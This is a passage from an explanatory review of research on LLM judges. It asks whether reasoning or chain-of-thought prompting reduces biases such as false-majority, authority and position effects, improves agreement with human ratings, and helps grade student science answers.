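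| Judge | Loss under a false majority claim (points) |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 |

Both reasoning models lost less than the non-reasoning models in their families, but far more than GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode. The choice of model therefore mattered more than reasoning did.

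On the exam questions, R1 was again steadier than V3. After a false majority claim, it kept 82% of its answers in both maths and chemistry, against 76% and 74% for V3. R1-70b was less steady than Llama 3.3, keeping 48% and 47% against 64% and 55%. The history and psychology figures are identical for each of the two reasoning models, which looks like a copying error. The claim that reasoning models are more robust on factual material therefore rests mainly on R1. R1 was also much more accurate before the false claim, scoring 92% in maths against 56% for V3.

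An invented expert endorsement of a wrong option produced the same split. Averaged across the four subjects, it lowered accuracy by about 11 points for R1 and 22 for V3, but by 20 for R1-70b and only 14 for Llama 3.3. In one chemistry case, R1 reached the right answer and then switched to the one the cited authority endorsed. On the preference pairs, however, endorsing the wrong answer often raised accuracy, and R1's rose from 68% to 81% on Emerton. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that the citation prompts a more thorough check, but a judge that simply distrusts citations would produce the same result, because only wrong answers carried one.

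Irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that "Answer A" will go hiking at the weekend, lowered the accuracy of the reasoning models less than that of the other models. On Emerton, such a remark about the better answer lowered R1's accuracy from 68% to 56% and V3's from 70% to 40%. On the exam questions, R1's accuracy changed by at most four points.

### A preference for the later answer

In these experiments, R1 favoured the answer in the second position. On Emerton, it chose the better answer 60% of the time when that answer came first and 85% when it came second. Averaged over the four preference datasets, the gap was 11 points in the same direction. Wang, Lou and colleagues propose that reasoning models learn from texts in which long deliberation precedes a final answer, and so treat whatever comes later as the more considered conclusion.

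Wang, Lou and colleagues placed the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The phrase adds no information about either answer, but it shifted verdicts towards the second. They call this superficial reflection bias. This is worrying for anyone who scores model outputs, since many models now routinely produce such phrases.

The effect is better established than its explanation. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model, preferred the later answer even more strongly than R1, with an average gap of about 35 points, and the inserted phrase affected it in a similar way. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute this to training data that the DeepSeek models share. If so, the bias comes from that data, and reasoning need not cause it. The test would also be more convincing if it included a neutral sentence in the same place, to show whether the reflective wording matters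 or any interruption has the same effect.

The preference for later answers also varies. In chemistry, V3 was right 57% of the time when the correct option came first and 37% when it came last. R1 was right 92% and 91% of the time, another case in which order has little effect on a model that can solve the problem.

### Telling the judge to resist bias

Wang, Lou and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a warning that named the four biases and told the judge, for example, to "shuffle the order mentally". The second was a self-check, which gave only a general instruction to examine its reasoning for bias and adjust. The third was a set of five worked examples in which the solution ignored a cue. The researchers tested all three on one preference dataset, Truthy, and on the chemistry questions. The table gives the five judges' average accuracy in percent.

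| Condition | No addition | Warning | Self-check | Worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False majority, Truthy | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| False majority, chemistry | 50 | 48 | 58 | 54 |
| False authority, Truthy | 64 | 66 | 65 | 78 |
| False authority, chemistry | 39 | 53 | 55 | 51 |
| Better answer first, Truthy | 70 | 68 | 69 | 65 |
| Better answer second, Truthy | 74 | 74 | 78 | 69 |
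| Correct option first, chemistry | 50 | 52 | 52 | 45 |
| Correct option last, chemistry | 42 | 43 | 42 | 41 |

Some of the gains against majority and authority claims are large. On chemistry questions, the self-check raised R1's accuracy from 81% to 92% under a false majority claim and from 78% to 87% under a false authority claim. But averages hide big differences between models. Worked examples raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 38 points on chemistry questions with a false majority claim and lowered GPT-4o's by 13.

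The best figures may also overstate how much worked examples reduce the bias. The five judges averaged 64% on Truthy without any majority claim, and 74% with a false majority claim and worked examples. The examples therefore did more than offset the false claim, and may have made the judges better in general. But the majority was always wrong in the test, and it was also wrong in the published example. A judge could have done well by learning to pick the answer the majority rejects, and it would then fail whenever the majority is right.

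None of the additions did much to reduce position bias. On Truthy, the average gap between first and last place was four points without any addition, six with the warning and nine with the self-check. A judge cannot check what its verdict would have been in the other order, but a tester can run it in both.

### Thinking in 2026 models

Position bias is now small in many judges, though reasoning is not the only possible cause. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented every pair of answers in both orders and measured the bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, meaning it chose one position about 69% of the time. The study predicted scores below 0.05 for three judges with a thinking architecture, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that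 low, at 0.038.

These models differ in size, training and developer, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of thinking. A judge can also reverse many verdicts after a swap and still score zero on this measure, as long as the reversals towards the first answer and towards the second cancel out.

Most experiments that switch thinking on and off in newer models test tasks related to scoring. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model decided whether to approve a request after seeing a past case and its recorded outcome. The recorded outcome shifted the approval rate by 55.1 points with thinking off and 37.5 with it on. This reduction is statistically significant, but part of it may come from a lower starting point, because thinking reduced the approval rate without a past case from 54.4% to 25.0%. The token limits also differed, at 16,000 with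 thinking on and 300 with it off. Unlike an author label, a past decision can be a legitimate reason to decide the same way.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking answers from five leading models. Thinking reduced inconsistency in judgments that involved demographic details in three of the models and increased it in none. However, the amount of reasoning varied widely, from an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

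*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched non-reasoning models on 30 tests of human cognitive biases such as anchoring. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family. Overall, the reasoning models were slightly more biased, with a pooled difference of +0.031, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.010 to +0.074). These were not scoring tasks, and 30 tests are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the results are evidence against a general rule that more reasoning reduces bias.

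### Reasons first by prompt

The evidence on CoT prompts is older and starts with the effect of answer order. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, on their answers to 80 questions. The usual prompt at the time asked for two scores and then an explanation, and told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement. Swapping the answers still changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions and ChatGPT's on 66. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

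Wang, Li and colleagues then moved the explanation in front of the scores, a method they call evidence calibration. Both prompts request an explanation, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of its position. Three of the researchers judged the same answers, and the table gives the percentage of model verdicts that matched their majority verdict.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
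| Scores, then explanation | 52.7 | 44.4 |
| Explanation, then scores | 56.5 | 52.6 |
| Average of six runs, explanation first | 60.9 | 55.6 |
| Average of three runs in each order, explanation first | 62.5 | 58.7 |

Putting the explanation first produced a modest gain, about three questions out of 80 for GPT-4. These figures measure agreement with people, so they don't show how often the new prompt still produced conflicting results. The last two rows both use six runs. Splitting the runs between the two orders worked better than leaving the order unbalanced, which suggests that some position bias remained even with the explanation first.

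Another test from the same year produced results unfavourable to CoT. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of them, the wrong answer looks better on the surface. One way to make such a pair is to have a weak model answer the instruction and a stronger model answer a similar but different one. The stronger model's answer is more polished but doesn't follow the original instruction. Human experts agree on the right choice 94% of the time, so a judge that prefers the more polished answer is making an error rather than showing a difference in taste.

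Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few general rules, such as prioritising how well an answer carries out the instruction, and compared its direct verdicts with those it gave after a short piece of reasoning. Reasoning lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 80.2%. Most of the drop came from the deceptive pairs, where accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. Reasoning also made GPT-4 more sensitive to order, as the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 91.8% to 88.3%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned more strongly towards the answer with better superficial qualities. If a judge first praises an answer's tone and layout, that praise is part of its input when it gives its verdict.

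Later models have done better on the same pairs. Soumik (2026), which shares the main title *Judging the Judges* with the paper by Shi and colleagues, tests remedies for bias. On 200 LLMBar pairs, an instruction to analyse step by step before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 74.0% to 87.0%. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained three or four points each, but these gains were not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 83.5%. Soumik already requested some reasoning along with the verdict in the baseline prompt and did not include Zeng and colleagues' rules, so better models are only one possible reason for the change from the earlier results.

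Soumik also measured biases using pairs of answers that should tie. When both answers had the same content but one was formatted and the other was plain prose, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted one. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. The CoT instruction reduced it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the bias remained. For length bias, no remedy, including the CoT instruction, worked across all the models. Before any remedy, Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers (+0.44) and Claude favoured shorter ones (−0.12), so a single instruction would have had to shift their preferences in opposite directions.

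Position bias on identical answers was already at most 0.04, so there was little to reduce. For real pairs, Soumik ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted. Claude's comparisons ended in ties 32.8% of the time with the basic prompt and 12.5% with a prompt that combined CoT and a rubric. Some of those ties were presumably genuine, but Soumik attributes the drop to verdicts changing less often when the order is swapped. Because the prompt combined CoT with a rubric, the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

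*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also tested the effect of removing the reasoning. Its judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before the verdict. When a modified prompt allowed only the verdict, consistency declined widely on both easy and hard comparisons, including agreement between a judge's pointwise scores and its pairwise choices. The strict instruction to give only a verdict may account for some of the decline, as it may have in Chiang and Lee's experiment with summaries.

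Reasoning first can also make a model more sensitive to order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models choose between options and estimated how strongly position affected their choices, with zero meaning no effect. A CoT prompt raised the estimate from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B it reversed the direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The models were expressing preferences, not scoring answers, which leaves even less to check than in an ordinary chat comparison and makes it easy for a model to find reasons for whichever option it leans towards.

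Lukassen and colleagues compared the 2026 language models they tested with eight typed decision models, which can't write text. Most of the eight are language models retrained to return a probability for each option. All eight had a position bias, which none of the 2026 language models showed. A claimed majority changed 6 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, which explained its verdicts, and 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. The difference may come from the missing explanation, the retraining, the form of the request or the way the verdict is read from the model. To find out whether the missing explanation is the cause, a researcher would have to ask Qwen3.8-27B for the verdict alone.

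## Does reasoning first bring scores closer to human judgement?

LLM judges' verdicts can be very uniform and still differ from people's. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge compared pairs of stories, one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, yet each correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33).

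Neither study compared the same judge with and without reasoning. Studies that did so on general text, such as summaries, translations and chatbot answers, found that reasoning first does not reliably raise agreement with people and often lowers it.

### Twenty datasets with and without reasoning

The broadest test is JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues introduced in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024). It combines 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged, ranging from single sentences (is this grammatical?) to recipes, dialogues, summaries and translations. Where possible, the models received the same instructions as the human raters. The researchers measured agreement with the human judgements using Cohen's kappa for labels such as "toxic" and Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, for graded scores.

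The standard prompt ended with "Do not explain your answer." For nine of the eleven models, Bavaresco and colleagues also tried a CoT prompt, which added "Let's think step by step" and required the model to name the label in a closing sentence. The table shows selected results, with the direct score before the arrow and the CoT score after it.

| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
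| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive answer pairs (LLMBar) | kappa | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.92 | −0.18 → −0.30 |
| Toxicity of chat prompts | kappa | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.22 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Solutions to maths problems, labels | kappa | 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 0.12 |
| Solutions to maths problems, grades | correlation | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
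| Recipes | correlation | 0.78 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.31 |
| English–German translations (2020) | correlation | 0.63 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.11 → 0.34 |

Some datasets have both labels and grades, so each model has 32 results. With CoT, GPT-4o's agreement rose in 8 of them, fell in 20 and stayed the same in 4. Llama-3.1-70B's rose in 13, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 3. The average correlation on graded items fell from 0.50 to 0.48 for GPT-4o and stayed at 0.43 for Llama-3.1-70B. The design may even have favoured CoT, because Chiang and Lee's results suggest that forbidding an explanation can make direct scores worse.

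On the deceptive pairs, where the wrong answer looks better, the effect of reasoning first depended on the model. It helped the two stronger models, and Llama-3.1-70B went from moderate to nearly perfect agreement with people. Llama-3.1-8B already agreed with people less often than chance would predict, and reasoning lowered its agreement further. In an earlier study, Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-4 less accurate on such pairs.

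In the maths rows, GPT-4o's agreement on labels halved, but its grades for solutions from the same dataset tracked people's as well as before. If reasoning had made GPT-4o worse at reading the solutions, the grades should have got worse too. The cause may be the closing sentence, "Therefore, [label] is correct", which is easy to confuse when the item is itself a solution that may or may not be correct. On a related set of solutions to everyday-knowledge questions, eight of the nine models had a negative kappa under CoT, which looks more like confused labels than poor judgement.

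Agreement also depends on the raters' expertise. On graded items, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. They add that people and models can seem to agree because they share a bias, so a CoT prompt that removed that bias could lower agreement with those raters.

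### Reasoning models on translations and summaries

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models at scoring summaries and translations. For summaries, the models were given the G-Eval prompt and tested on SummEval, which has human scores for four qualities, and Eval4NLP, which has a single quality score. For translations, the prompt asked both kinds of model to list errors and their severity, so this comparison measures what trained reasoning adds to a written error list.

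The table gives the correlation with human scores, with the ordinary model before the arrow and the reasoning model after it. The summary columns use Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, and the translation columns use Pearson's correlation.

| Models | SummEval average | Eval4NLP | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 0.44 |
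| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 version | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.52 → 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → R1 version | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.52 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 version | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.49 → 0.37 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini → o3-mini, high effort | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.41 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

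In the four open-model pairs, the reasoning model's scores agreed less with human judgement than its counterpart's in 19 of 20 comparisons. Results for the OpenAI pair were mixed, with large gains on two translation tasks. Some of the losses may come from the effect of DeepSeek's training on the models' general abilities rather than from the reasoning itself.

o3-mini provides a cleaner test, because the researchers could change its reasoning effort without changing the model. Going from low to high effort raised its correlation from 0.47 to 0.58 on English–German translations and from 0.49 to 0.57 on Chinese–English. On both summary datasets, it changed by no more than 0.002. Translation errors are specific things that a longer search can turn up, whereas a summary's relevance is a more general impression.

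The reasoning model did better on factual consistency in only two of the five pairs, although checking a summary against its article should also benefit from a longer search. R1 did much better than V3 (0.57 against 0.33), and the R1 version of Qwen beat the original (0.54 against 0.45). In the other three pairs the reasoning model did worse, with o3-mini well below GPT-4o-mini (0.24 against 0.43).

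Reasoning first made little difference when models ranked whole translation systems. Every model ranked 90 to 94% of system pairs the same way people did, because errors on individual passages largely average out. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems translates better has little reason to make the model reason first.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* avoids the problem of mismatched models by switching thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 judges, which have 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Across three benchmarks, as in the paper's individual cases, thinking improved accuracy most in maths and coding, but improved it only slightly or lowered it in safety and knowledge. Choosing the right mode for each item could have helped the larger judges less, because they were already more accurate without thinking.

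### The most likely score and the average score

One reason CoT can lower agreement is how testers read the score. They usually keep only the most likely score, the mode of the model's score distribution, whereas G-Eval uses the probability-weighted mean.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two readings with and without CoT. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, including Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for evaluation. They tested the judges on the 2,985 answer pairs in RewardBench and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs where all the human raters agreed. Pointwise scoring used a scale from 1 to 9, and a judge earned one point when the better answer scored higher and half a point for a tie.

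The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because it breaks ties. With direct scoring, the mode gave both answers the same score on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time. Because a tie counts as half correct, breaking ties added about 3.7 percentage points to accuracy for GPT-4o (0.17 × 0.22) and about 6.7 for Llama (0.35 × 0.19), out of total gains of 4.0 and 7.1 points.

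In the CoT condition, the judge wrote a brief explanation before the mark. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for pointwise scoring, in percent.

| Judge | Mode, CoT | Mode, direct | Mean, CoT | Mean, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

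Removing CoT raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points with the mode and 6.5 points with the mean. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested pairwise scoring, in which the judge marks both answers in one prompt. Across the two formats, direct scoring beat CoT in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean.

That count overstates the case against CoT for a capable judge. Small models account for nearly all of the average gain from omitting CoT. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points on RewardBench, and its pointwise accuracy on MT-Bench was slightly higher with CoT (83.6% against 83.2%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

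### How one trace discards uncertainty

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the small models' losses to a narrowing of the score distribution. On a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench averaged 0.039 with CoT and 0.103 without (about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the original nine-point scale). For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.060 and 0.101.

In an invented example, people prefer summary B to summary A because A contains a sentence that may misstate the article. The judge gives a summary 7 if it finds no error and 4 if it finds one. In direct scoring, its probabilities for A are 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 4. For B, they are 0.9 and 0.1.

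Suppose the judge uses CoT, writing one trace for each summary, and finds no error in either summary. After writing "the summary is accurate", the judge gives a 7 with probability 0.98 and a 4 with probability 0.02.

| Reading | Summary A | Summary B | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, mode | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Direct, mean | 5.8 | 6.7 | B |
| One trace, mean | 6.94 | 6.94 | Tie |

The judge's direct scores for A had a standard deviation of 1.47 points, and their mean reflected this uncertainty. The reasoning trace favoured A, and the standard deviation fell to 0.42. Taking the mean after a single trace can't recover the uncertainty, because it now lies in the other traces the judge could have written.

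A narrower distribution does no harm when the judge resolves its doubt correctly, as it might have done here by comparing the doubtful sentence with the article in its trace. Judges should do this most often on problems they can solve, yet Llama-3.1-8B did worse with CoT even in RewardBench's Reasoning category, at 70.2% against 81.9% for direct scoring with the mean. Jayarao and colleagues found large gains from thinking in the same category, but their Qwen3 judges had been trained to reason at length. A small ordinary model that writes a brief explanation may narrow the distribution without checking much.

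### When CoT still helped

When testers used only the most likely score, CoT slightly improved GPT-4o's pointwise accuracy, from 84.0% to 85.1% on RewardBench and from 80.5% to 81.9% on MT-Bench. This matters because some providers do not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the mean score.

CoT helped small models much more in pairwise ranking, where they had to name the better answer without scoring either one. On MT-Bench, removing CoT lowered Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy from 75.4% to 33.4%, even with the mean. Guessing would have earned 50%, so without CoT the model tended to choose the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.0% to 76.5% and Mistral-7B from 73.5% to 65.5%.

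Wang, Zhang and Choi believe that comparing two answers at once is harder for a judge, so in small models the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of uncertainty. GPT-4o, by contrast, had its best RewardBench result, 90.5%, when it ranked the answers without CoT.

Changing the format removed most of the need for reasoning. Prometheus's direct accuracy on MT-Bench was 80.9% when it marked both answers before comparing them and 81.6% with pointwise scoring, compared with 75.4% for ranking with CoT. Writing two marks may act as a short intermediate step.

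*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports a similar difference between weaker and stronger judges on hard comparisons, though it measures consistency instead of agreement with people. When judges gave no explanation, weaker ones such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

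### Averaging several traces

A single trace may hide the judge's uncertainty, but sampling several should reveal it. Suppose the judge in the summary example finds an error in 40% of its traces for A and 10% of its traces for B, and always takes off the same amount when it finds one. With one random trace per summary, it scores B higher 36% of the time and usually gives a tie. When its scores are averaged over five traces per summary, B scores higher 79% of the time and A 6%.

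Taking the most common mark from the five traces works much worse. Most traces for A find no error, so A usually gets a 7, the same as B. The two tie 68% of the time, and B scores higher only 31% of the time. More traces would make ties more common, because taking the most common mark discards the minority of traces that found the error.

Averaging restores the spread across reasoning traces, which may differ from the spread in direct scoring. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one trace per judgement, so their results do not show whether averaging would close the gap. In the 2023 experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues, averaging six explanation-first runs brought GPT-4's scores closer to human judgements than a single run did, which is encouraging.

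Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) examined this question with three reasoning models in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. Each model compared two texts several times, half the time in each order, and voted for the first, the second or a tie. Once a model had written its reasoning trace, its vote was nearly certain, which is consistent with the narrowing that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured.

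A majority vote treats a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split alike. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead calculated a margin from the a votes for one text and the b votes for the other:

s = ½ ln((a + 1) / (b + 1))

A 5–4 split gives a margin of 0.09, and a 9–0 split gives 1.15. A second quantity, the tie rate, measures how often the judge voted for a tie. The tester fits a small statistical model to a few dozen comparisons with known verdicts, then uses it to turn the margin and the tie rate into probabilities for the three verdicts. The method chooses the verdict with the lowest expected error, counting a reversed preference as twice as bad as a mistaken tie.

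The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The last three tasks come from RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench.

| Task | Majority of 4 | Majority of 12 | Calibrated, 4 | Calibrated, 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 60.7 |
| Factuality | 45.0 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Maths | 65.8 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Precise instructions | 55.6 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 60.5 |

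Going from 4 to 12 traces made the majority vote more accurate on both translation tasks but less accurate on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. Missed ties were a large part of the problem. On the factuality task, 53% of the pairs were true ties, but the majority vote called only about 6% of them ties. More votes from the same judge cannot correct this bias, but the calibrated method can because it learns from labelled examples how often ties occur. Its advantage comes partly from those labels, not only from better use of the traces.

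Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the calibrated judge with eight human raters of Chinese–English translations, testing each rater and the judge against the majority of the other raters. The judge matched the majority better than four of the eight raters did when it used 2 traces, and better than seven when it used 12. Further traces added little on most tasks.

Twelve traces of 200 tokens each use 2,400 output tokens per comparison, while a direct score uses one. All the judges in this experiment reasoned before voting, so the results don't show whether 12 traces agree with people better than the mean of a single direct score. That comparison would show whether reasoning does more than recover the judge's uncertainty using many more tokens.

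*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) estimated that uncertainty with a linear probe trained on the internal activations of reasoning judges. The probe's confidence estimates matched the judges' accuracy better than estimates from repeated sampling did, and they took about a tenth of the computation. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes training the judge to reproduce the spread of human scores, so that its output reflects disagreement among people.

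## Does it help in grading students' answers and essays?

In experiments on student work, the large gains came from giving the model a rubric. Making it reason before scoring helped on some questions and hurt on others, though several of the relevant studies never compared scores with and without reasoning. Short science answers seem well suited to chain-of-thought prompting because the grader usually has a rubric, the questions have definite answers, and many wrong answers contain a logical error, but these experiments don't show a consistent benefit.

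### Six prompts for the same answers

Lee, Latif and colleagues (2024), in *Applying large language models and chain-of-thought for automatic scoring*, used GPT-4 to mark 1,650 answers by American middle-school students under six prompts. They ran the experiment in 2023 and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The design is still instructive because it mixes the effect of reasoning with that of a rubric.

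The six questions ask how heating or cooling a substance changes the motion of its particles. In one, students explain what happens when water vapour from a hot shower reaches a cold mirror. The rubric for that question has two components: the vapour changes from gas to liquid, and this happens because its particles slow down. An answer with both is "Proficient", one with only one is "Developing" and one with neither is "Beginning". Three of the questions use all three levels, and the other three use only "Proficient" and "Beginning".

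Human scorers had already marked the answers, and their agreement was above 0.75 (kappa) on every question. Lee and colleagues sampled similar numbers of answers at each level where they could, because raw accuracy misleads when one mark dominates. For one question, about 78% of the original answers were marked "Beginning".

Three of the prompts contained no marked examples, and three contained four each. Each set had one prompt without CoT, one with CoT, and one with CoT plus the question and its rubric. CoT meant adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts without examples, and including a human scorer's written reasoning for each mark in the prompts with examples. The table gives GPT-4's average accuracy over the six questions, in percent.

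| Marked examples | No CoT | CoT | CoT, question and rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.87 | 55.32 | 68.31 |
| Four | 66.04 | 65.15 | 69.75 |

CoT on its own changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. Adding CoT, the question and the rubric together raised accuracy by 13.44 points without examples and by 3.71 points with them. Lee and colleagues conclude that CoT is effective when it comes with a rubric. They report the larger gain as "13.44%", next to a gain of 12.6% from adding examples, but the first figure is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. As a relative increase, the 13.44-point gain would be about 24%.

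### Two missing comparisons

None of the six prompts contains the rubric without CoT, so the 13.44-point gain could come from the rubric, the reasoning or the combination.

The results by level suggest that much of GPT-4's accuracy came from the rubric. The table shows how many answers GPT-4 scored correctly on one three-level question, using the two CoT prompts without examples.

| Human mark | Answers | Correct with CoT only | Correct with CoT, question and rubric |
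| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proficient | 110 | 21 | 47 |
| Developing | 80 | 61 | 55 |
| Beginning | 120 | 33 | 82 |

Without the rubric, GPT-4 graded most middle-level answers correctly but misgraded most answers at either end. The rubric states where levels such as "Developing" begin and end. A model that hasn't read it has to guess, because it can't work out those boundaries by reasoning about a student's answer. Jayarao and colleagues' safety comparisons were similar, in that a rubric gave models a policy they could not work out by thinking.

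The other gap is that even the prompts labelled "no CoT" asked for reasoning. All six prompts told GPT-4 to "Begin your evaluation by providing a short explanation" and to give the rating afterwards. The 0.45-point difference between the CoT prompt and the prompt without CoT or examples therefore measures only the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt that already asks for an explanation before the score.

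GPT-4 returned marks without reasoning under only one prompt, the one with four examples and no CoT, because it copied the format of the examples. The experiment therefore has only one comparison of reasoning with no reasoning, between that prompt and its CoT version. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning written into the CoT version also gives GPT-4 part of the rubric, by naming its components and quoting the words that earn them. This extra information should have favoured CoT, but average accuracy fell by 0.89 points with CoT.

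### Where reasoned examples did harm

One question accounts for that fall. The reasoned examples raised accuracy on four of the six questions, by 2 to 9 points, and lowered it on a fifth by 3 points. On the sixth, J6_3, accuracy fell from 45.00% to 23.85%. Without J6_3, the average would have risen from 70.2% to 73.4%.

The next table breaks down the result for J6_3. The published figures by level appear to have the Proficient and Beginning columns swapped for this question, so the counts below use the order that reproduces the overall accuracy.

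| Human mark | Answers | Examples with marks only | Examples with reasoning | Examples with reasoning, plus question and rubric | No examples, CoT, question and rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proficient | 20 | 12 | 18 | 14 | 2 |
| Developing | 120 | 41 | 3 | 6 | 31 |
| Beginning | 120 | 64 | 41 | 90 | 120 |

GPT-4 overrated 79 of the weakest ("Beginning") answers when the examples included reasoning, compared with 56 when they had only marks. A likely reason is that the reasoning refers to components that the prompt never defines, so GPT-4 has to infer them from four answers. Adding the rubric corrected most of these errors but did little for the "Developing" answers. GPT-4 did best on this question with the rubric and no examples.

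One of the examples for the shower question shows how a person's reasoning can pass on a shortcut to the model. The student wrote that the molecules are getting warmer, moving faster and "turning into a gas". The opposite happens at a cold mirror, and the rubric's first component requires a change from gas to liquid. Yet the written reasoning credits the student's phrase as that component and rates the answer "Developing". As in the dough problem, the answer has the right topic but the wrong direction, and here the prompt gives the model an example of ignoring the reversal. Accuracy on the question still rose from 59.17% to 68.06% with the reasoned examples. If the human scorers were equally lenient with other answers, learning their leniency would improve agreement with them.

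Lee and colleagues also tried majority voting with the fullest prompt. With GPT-4, a vote over three runs at a setting that gave more varied output reached 68.02%, compared with 69.75% for a single run at the most predictable setting. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 63.50% and 63.31%. GPT-3.5 once found the only component that the rubric required but still marked the answer "Beginning", so correct reasoning did not guarantee the corresponding mark.

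### A rubric without reasoning

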